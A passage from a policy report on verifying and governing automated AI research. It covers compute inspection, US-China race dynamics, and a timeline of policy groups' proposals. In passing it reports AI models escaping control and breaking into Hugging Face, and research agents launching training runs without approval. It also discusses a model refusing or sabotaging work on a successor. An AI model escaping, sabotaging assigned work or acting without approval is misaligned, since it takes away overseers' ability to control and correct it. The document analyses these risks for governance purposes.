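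If the company instead spent the same compute on 10,000 experiments that its agents design, each using 10²² operations, one experiment would occupy about 116 chips for a day. Ten sites with 1,300 chips each could finish all of them in the same 90 days, with each site running about eleven at a time. A site that size would fit in a warehouse. Each experiment would use one ten-thousandth of the compute set as the legal threshold, so a treaty that limited only large runs would not cover any of them.

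The agents themselves are even harder to find. An agent planning an experiment and a customer's agent planning a holiday both use a finished model to turn text into more text, so the chips do the same kind of work in both cases. Because no meter can show whether an AI or a person chose the experiment, inspectors would have to search records and ask the staff.

### What inspectors could check

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would miss | What is ready |
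|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | How much compute a country has | Undeclared sites, and the purpose of the work | Counting chips; not chips that report on their own work |
| Allocation of compute | How much goes to customers, training and research | Mislabeled jobs | Re-running jobs in research settings; not between rival countries |
| Logs | Who or what chose each experiment | Deleted or altered records, and approvals without review | The logs; not a reader both sides trust |
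| Staff interviews | Whether people direct and understand the work | What staff don't know or are afraid to say | Interviews themselves; not protection for those who talk |

Counting chips is the most mature method, but small errors matter. If a country with a million chips declared only 970,000, the undeclared 3 percent could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough for two training runs at the threshold or 23,000 of the small experiments.

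To check how a company divides its compute, inspectors could compare the text its models generate with the text it bills to customers. The rest would be free services and internal use, including research agents. They could then re-run a sample of jobs. MIRI has found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough about how it ran them. That makes re-running a stricter test, because inspectors would not have to allow for rounding errors. But they would need the model and its data, which are the secrets a rival most wants. The countries would probably have to do the re-running in a sealed facility that both had inspected, which no rivals have tried.

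Logs contain the best evidence of who chose each experiment, but there are far too many for people to read. Even Anthropic's staff review only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that its monitoring system flags. Foreign inspectors would need an AI to read the logs, and the United States and China would each have reason to distrust a model the other had built. An American model might copy Chinese research methods, and a Chinese model might ignore Chinese violations. The two countries would have to agree on one model and examine both it and the machine it ran on.

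Inspectors could interview staff without new technology, and could adapt the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for companies. Large secret programs have often depended on many people keeping quiet, so staff are a useful source of information. Interviews become less useful as research is automated, because a laboratory whose agents do most of the work needs fewer people who know what it is doing, and full automation could leave inspectors with almost no one to interview.

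The remaining methods, such as the power meters and secure chips that the Institute for Progress wants to fund, are not ready for use. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, as proof that rivals can verify limits on complex technology. But it also says that such verification systems took decades to build and that there isn't that much time.

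Negotiators could choose a cruder rule that is easier to check, such as requiring each country to switch off a share of its chips. Inspectors can see whether a data center is running. But each company would decide which work to cut first. In the earlier example, a company uses 22 of its 100 units of compute for experiments that agents design. If it had to switch off half its chips, it would have 50 units left and could keep using 22 for that research by turning customers away. The rule would force a cut in that research only if it required switching off more than 78 percent of the chips, which would also stop a great deal of useful work.

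### Whether a limit hands the lead to rivals

The main argument against slowing down is that a rival will carry on. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the race can't slow down and describes Anthropic's conditions as an extremely complex process of arms control. The argument is strongest against a limit that one country imposes on itself. The Institute for Progress puts America's lead over China at about eight months. If a law halved the pace of American companies while Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would be gone in 16 months, or in eight under a full pause. An American company that believed it was safer than its rivals would then, in its own view, have made the world less safe by stopping.

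Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Promises to slow down are then worthless without penalties for breaking them. But the comparison assumes that the winner benefits from winning. If a race would end with nobody in control of the result, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that has stopped, and the only obstacle to a slowdown is that neither can be sure the other has stopped. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, expects that no nation would win such a race. For governments that agree, good inspection might be enough to sustain a slowdown. Trump has said that the main thing that matters in AI is beating China, which suggests that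 Washington does not yet agree.

The simplest reply to the competition argument is to make each country's limits conditional on the other's, as Anthropic proposes. No country would then have to give up its lead for nothing, but no limits would take effect until verification worked. A country with a lead can accept imperfect verification, however. Suppose both countries agree to pause and China secretly continues at its normal pace. It would need eight months to catch up, or four if automation had doubled its pace. The United States would still be ahead in either case if inspectors found the violation within three months. China would have no lead to protect it if the United States cheated, so it would have reason to demand better inspection or something in return.

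Another reply is that a follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. Willison describes Amodei calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations," in which companies train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. If Chinese developers gain as much from distillation as Amodei fears, slower American progress would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than the simple calculation suggests. How much longer is unknown, and the effect would shrink as Chinese companies automated their own research.

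Export controls on chips could also limit how quickly China catches up during an American slowdown, but they make an agreement harder to reach. BigGo Finance reports that the US tightened its restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit. A government has little reason to let a rival count its chips while that rival is denying it more.

China has its own reasons to want control over AI. At the September summit, Xi urged that the technology stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers preparing for some of the same risks that worry Anthropic's researchers. This weakens the assumption that China would race regardless of what the United States did, though a leader's statement at a summit is weak evidence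 of what a country will do.

How American companies argue for a slowdown affects whether China listens. When Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September, Amodei also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Amodei's argument may help persuade Washington to back a slowdown that keeps America ahead, but Beijing is unlikely to accept inspections under an agreement promoted that way.

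## Why few policy groups took up the issue, and who works on it now

Scientists meeting in Beijing called self-improving AI a red line in March 2024, but for the next two years very few policy groups worked out what a law on automated research should require. Of the twelve groups in the table, one had made a concrete proposal by the end of 2024, and four had done so by the end of 2025. Seven made their first concrete proposal between August and December 2026.

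| Group | Base | Earliest proposal identified | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | UK | October 2024 | A ban on AI that improves other AI |
| Forethought | UK | March 2025 | An agreed trigger point, and ways to slow the fastest stage |
| Apollo Research | UK | April 2025 | Company safety frameworks that cover internal use |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | US | 2025 | An international halt to work on superintelligence |
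| GovAI | UK | March 2026 | Fourteen measures, with confidential reports to governments |
| Institute for Progress | US | August 2026 | Voluntary publication of automation figures, and more money for CAISI |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | US | August 2026 | Compulsory quarterly reports |
| The Future Society | US and EU | September 2026 | A common threshold that independent experts verify |
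| CeSIA | France | September 2026 | The same |
| Future of Life Institute | US | September 2026 | A limit on self-improvement until research makes it safe |
| Encode | US | December 2026 | Becker's California bill, with monthly reports and a possible cap |
| Secure AI Project | US | December 2026 | The same |

The table includes only groups that now have a proposal, so it doesn't show how many still have none. It may also make the change look too sudden. The principles from the Future of Life Institute's 2017 Asilomar conference already called for strict controls on AI designed to improve itself recursively. In a 2023 open letter, the institute asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Neither text contained a rule on automated research that a legislature could have passed. Encode and the Secure AI Project may also have argued for such rules before they sponsored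 Becker's bill.

### The early proposals

ControlAI wrote *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) almost two years before Anthropic first published an estimate of how much of its research was led by AI. The plan set out conditions for avoiding human extinction, including "No AIs improving other AIs." One commenter suspected that this condition would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful.

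Both parts of that objection have held up fairly well. AI now writes most of the code at leading companies, so a literal ban would stop nearly all of their development. ControlAI's 2026 draft for the UK is narrower, but a company might avoid it by approving each stage in advance. The British government still opposed the resulting bill.

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, studied the wider problem. Its March 2025 paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argued that very few people in power were taking the prospect of such an explosion seriously. One reason it suggested is that if each advance is modest, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something serious is happening. Governments and companies could therefore choose a trigger point in advance, such as AI automating half the labor of machine learning researchers. They would need to define "automating", since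 Anthropic would be well past that point if collaboration with AI counted and well short of it if only AI-led work did.

Forethought also described three ways to slow an intelligence explosion:

1. The leading country could build a lead large enough that it could afford to go slowly at the most dangerous stage. It might keep that lead by credibly promising to share power and benefits with the countries behind it.
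2. Governments could adopt rules that make sense anyway, such as mandatory testing before release, which would also reduce the peak speed. Forethought thought these would probably need international agreement.
3. Developers could start the explosion earlier, so that it would last longer and the fastest stage would be less extreme.

The third is an argument against slowing research now. Suppose better software can make AI a thousand times more capable per chip before a shortage of chips stops progress. If human researchers find a hundredfold improvement before AI takes over their work, automated research can add only another tenfold. If a cap holds human researchers to a tenfold improvement, AI could add a hundredfold, possibly very fast. But the argument depends on a fixed ceiling on software, which nobody has measured. Starting automated research earlier would also give regulators less time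 to prepare.

By September 2026, over two dozen national leaders had backed a joint call for people to stay in control of AI, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect welcomed both in its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with CeSIA and The Future Society. Twenty-two organizations had signed it by September 28. They want governments to use the companies' own limits to set a common threshold, and an independent authority to enforce safety requirements, including for internal models. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish what they found, which METR could not fully do at Anthropic.

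The signatories did not specify a threshold. The companies' limits range from a doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic to a fivefold speed-up at OpenAI, so a government that wanted to use them would still have to choose one. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, also asked countries to invest in hardware for verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Brakel warned governments not to give companies a "liability shield" in return for accepting inspectors.

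### Why most groups came late

Policy groups rarely explain why they did not work on an issue, so the explanations below are mostly inferences from when groups acted and what they were doing before.

The best-supported explanation is that the subject seemed speculative. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), many descriptions of AI that builds better AI had focused on dramatic scenarios in which full automation arrives quickly. Observers disagreed about whether researchers' use of AI tools was the start of a feedback loop or something much more mundane. In 2025, Charles Foster of METR was quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* as saying there was a "big gap" between one benchmark of AI research skills and what real research would need. In November 2026, Salvaggio still called recursive self-improvement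 a speculative concept.

The timing fits this explanation, because policy writing tended to follow events at the companies. In early 2026, OpenAI released a coding model that it said had helped build itself. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a newsletter essay on what policymakers should do, opened with that news. The Future of Life Institute issued a statement on June 8, soon after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. The Institute for Progress wrote its August report in response to the statement by AI company employees, and ARI published its plan after the summer's security incidents. That month, the introduction to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* called this issue the biggest question in the debate over slowing AI.

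Specialists took the idea more seriously. Google DeepMind and Anthropic already had thresholds for automated research in 2024. When Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers for a study published in 2026, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Policy groups that found the subject speculative were therefore probably judging it by both the technical evidence and what politicians would accept.

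Another explanation is that the companies hold the data. Chan and colleagues write that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside the companies seeing it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a blog version of the Institute for Progress report, notes that no disclosure requirement covers the "vast majority" of the relevant information. A group without data can still propose that companies disclose it, as GovAI researchers did in March 2026, six months before Anthropic published its automation index. But the shortage of data does explain why nobody could say how much automated research a cap should allow.

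The harm is also indirect, which makes it hard to describe in a statute. A drafter can name the act of helping someone make a nerve agent, but automated research might do its damage by leaving regulators too little time or by producing a successor whose flaws appear a year later. California's SB 53 keeps to harms that drafters could describe, so its definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents. The difficulty probably delayed proposals, but once there was political interest, legislators went ahead in 2026 with proposals whose definitions were missing or easy to evade.

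Groups were also busy with other issues. Forethought observed in 2025 that even people who took an intelligence explosion seriously had concentrated on a few risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control of AI. Encode and the Secure AI Project spent much of that year on SB 53, which both sponsored. Encode and ARI also campaigned against a federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. These campaigns probably took staff away from work on automated AI research, since the organizations are small, but this is an inference. The work on SB 53 was still useful, because the bill became the first American law to require companies to address the risks of using their own models internally.

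Small budgets are a weaker explanation. The Future of Life Institute, which calls itself the world's largest AI think tank, has just over 35 full-time staff, while Anthropic has more than 5,000, judging by the share who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But ControlAI, Forethought and Apollo Research are small too, and they took up the issue first. Lack of money probably affected the quality of proposals more than whether groups made any. Anyone can call for a limit in a one-page statement, but writing measurement rules that work at five companies takes specialists and months of access.

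The last explanation is that rules on research are unpopular. The evidence supports this for companies and governments, since trade groups opposed even SB 53 and the British government rejected a ban on superintelligence. There is less evidence about voters, because the AI Policy Institute's poll asked about a kill switch, not limits on research. By September 2026, there were bills in two countries, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), so unpopularity with governments was no longer keeping the question off the agenda.

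The range of groups working on the issue has also widened. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, drew attention to undisclosed internal models. Chan's co-authors include researchers from the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank.

### Principled reasons to stay away

Some experts think limiting automated research is the wrong priority. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI might greatly speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Two of them made a similar case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*,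 published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

They also argue that some of the industry's fiercest critics, like its chief executives, expect superintelligence to sweep aside every obstacle. These critics therefore treat slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they want a broad set of defenses, with most emphasis on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience the most neglected defense today.

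This is a reason to doubt caps and bans, but not disclosure. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement themselves, because they want early warning. They distrust tests that a computer can grade, so they give agents long, open-ended research projects instead. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that frontier agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

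Their argument is strongest for effects that depend on institutions such as hospitals or drug regulators adopting AI. It is weaker for harm that a model can do without anyone's cooperation. OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face without any institution having to change, although better defenses might have kept them out. The argument is also weaker for AI research, because the organizations that have to change are the AI companies, and they change fast, as the growth of AI-led work at Anthropic shows.

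The legal scholar Peter Salib raises a different doubt. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that an AI pursuing its own goals would have the same reason to fear a smarter successor that people have, since the successor might not share those goals. If self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, regulators should put more effort into other risks. This argument may apply to a future model that chooses whether to build a successor, but today's research agents work on new models because companies tell them to. To avoid building a successor it feared, a model under such orders would have to refuse or sabotage the work, which would be a danger in itself.

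Others worry that regulators could misuse their powers. Chan and colleagues support constraints on automated research but warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favored. The Institute for Progress has a similar concern. The risk is greatest when officials can pause or license research at their discretion, and smaller when every company above a fixed size has the same reporting duty.

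### What the G20 principles allow

Opponents of new rules can also cite principles for governing emerging technologies that G20 ministers endorsed on September 2, 2026, at a meeting in North Carolina. The Star reported that the principles called on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI.

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) does not mention new regulatory bodies. In it, ministers aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". Automated AI research is a good candidate for that exception, because a medical regulator can oversee an AI tool that reads scans, but no existing regulator supervises how an AI company designs its next model.

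The principles still favor light regulation. They encourage governments to consider what is lost by delaying a technology and to offer companies exemptions from some rules for supervised experiments. In their joint statement, the G20 (2026) ministers warned that inflexible regulation can restrict innovation, but also called on members to develop their own policies. The principles are not binding. A government could therefore adopt a disclosure duty, or even a cap, without contradicting them, though it might find the cap harder to justify.

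### Work that still lacks people

More groups now call for rules than do the technical work the rules would need, such as settling definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that reviewed OpenAI's plan, has started a Recursive Self-Improvement Initiative. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Jackson), the first part of a series, the institute's director for AI security research asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

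Legislators need a definition of fully automated AI research that they can copy into a bill. It would have to settle whether research counts as human-led when the person who approved it did not understand it, which the UK draft and the accounts of Becker's bill leave open. It would also have to distinguish an agent that chooses its own research question from a program that tries a thousand settings somebody has specified. Drafters could test a definition on invented cases and have a company's lawyers look for ways around it. That would cost much less than discovering the gaps in court.

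Auditing compute records is a larger job, and METR did not finish its attempt at Anthropic. Suppose a law required monthly audits at five companies, with 200 experiments sampled at each. That sample would give auditors a 98 percent chance of catching a company that mislabels 2 percent of its experiments. If it takes half a day to trace one experiment through the records and find out who chose it, the audits would take 500 days of work a month, or about 25 full-time auditors, ten times the team METR sent to Anthropic. Few people have the right skills, and most of them could earn far more at the companies they would be auditing.

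The least developed work is planning how a government would respond to an alarming report. Chan and colleagues argue that officials must prepare before an intelligence explosion starts, because it would move faster than normal policymaking. They recommend emergency plans, simulated crises and procedures agreed in advance with data center operators. Fist and colleagues want the White House to assign responsibilities to agencies, and want CAISI to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

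If Example Labs, the imaginary company in ARI's reporting scheme, notified a regulator that its agents had begun launching training runs without approval, officials would have to decide whether to ask for the logs, how many days to give the company to supply them, and what finding would justify an order to stop. They would also need to know whether they could stop only those runs. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause specific research workloads, so that a government would not have to choose between doing nothing and shutting down a service that hospitals use. But officials could not tell from the chips which agents were doing research, so a selective pause would work only if companies had labeled those jobs beforehand.
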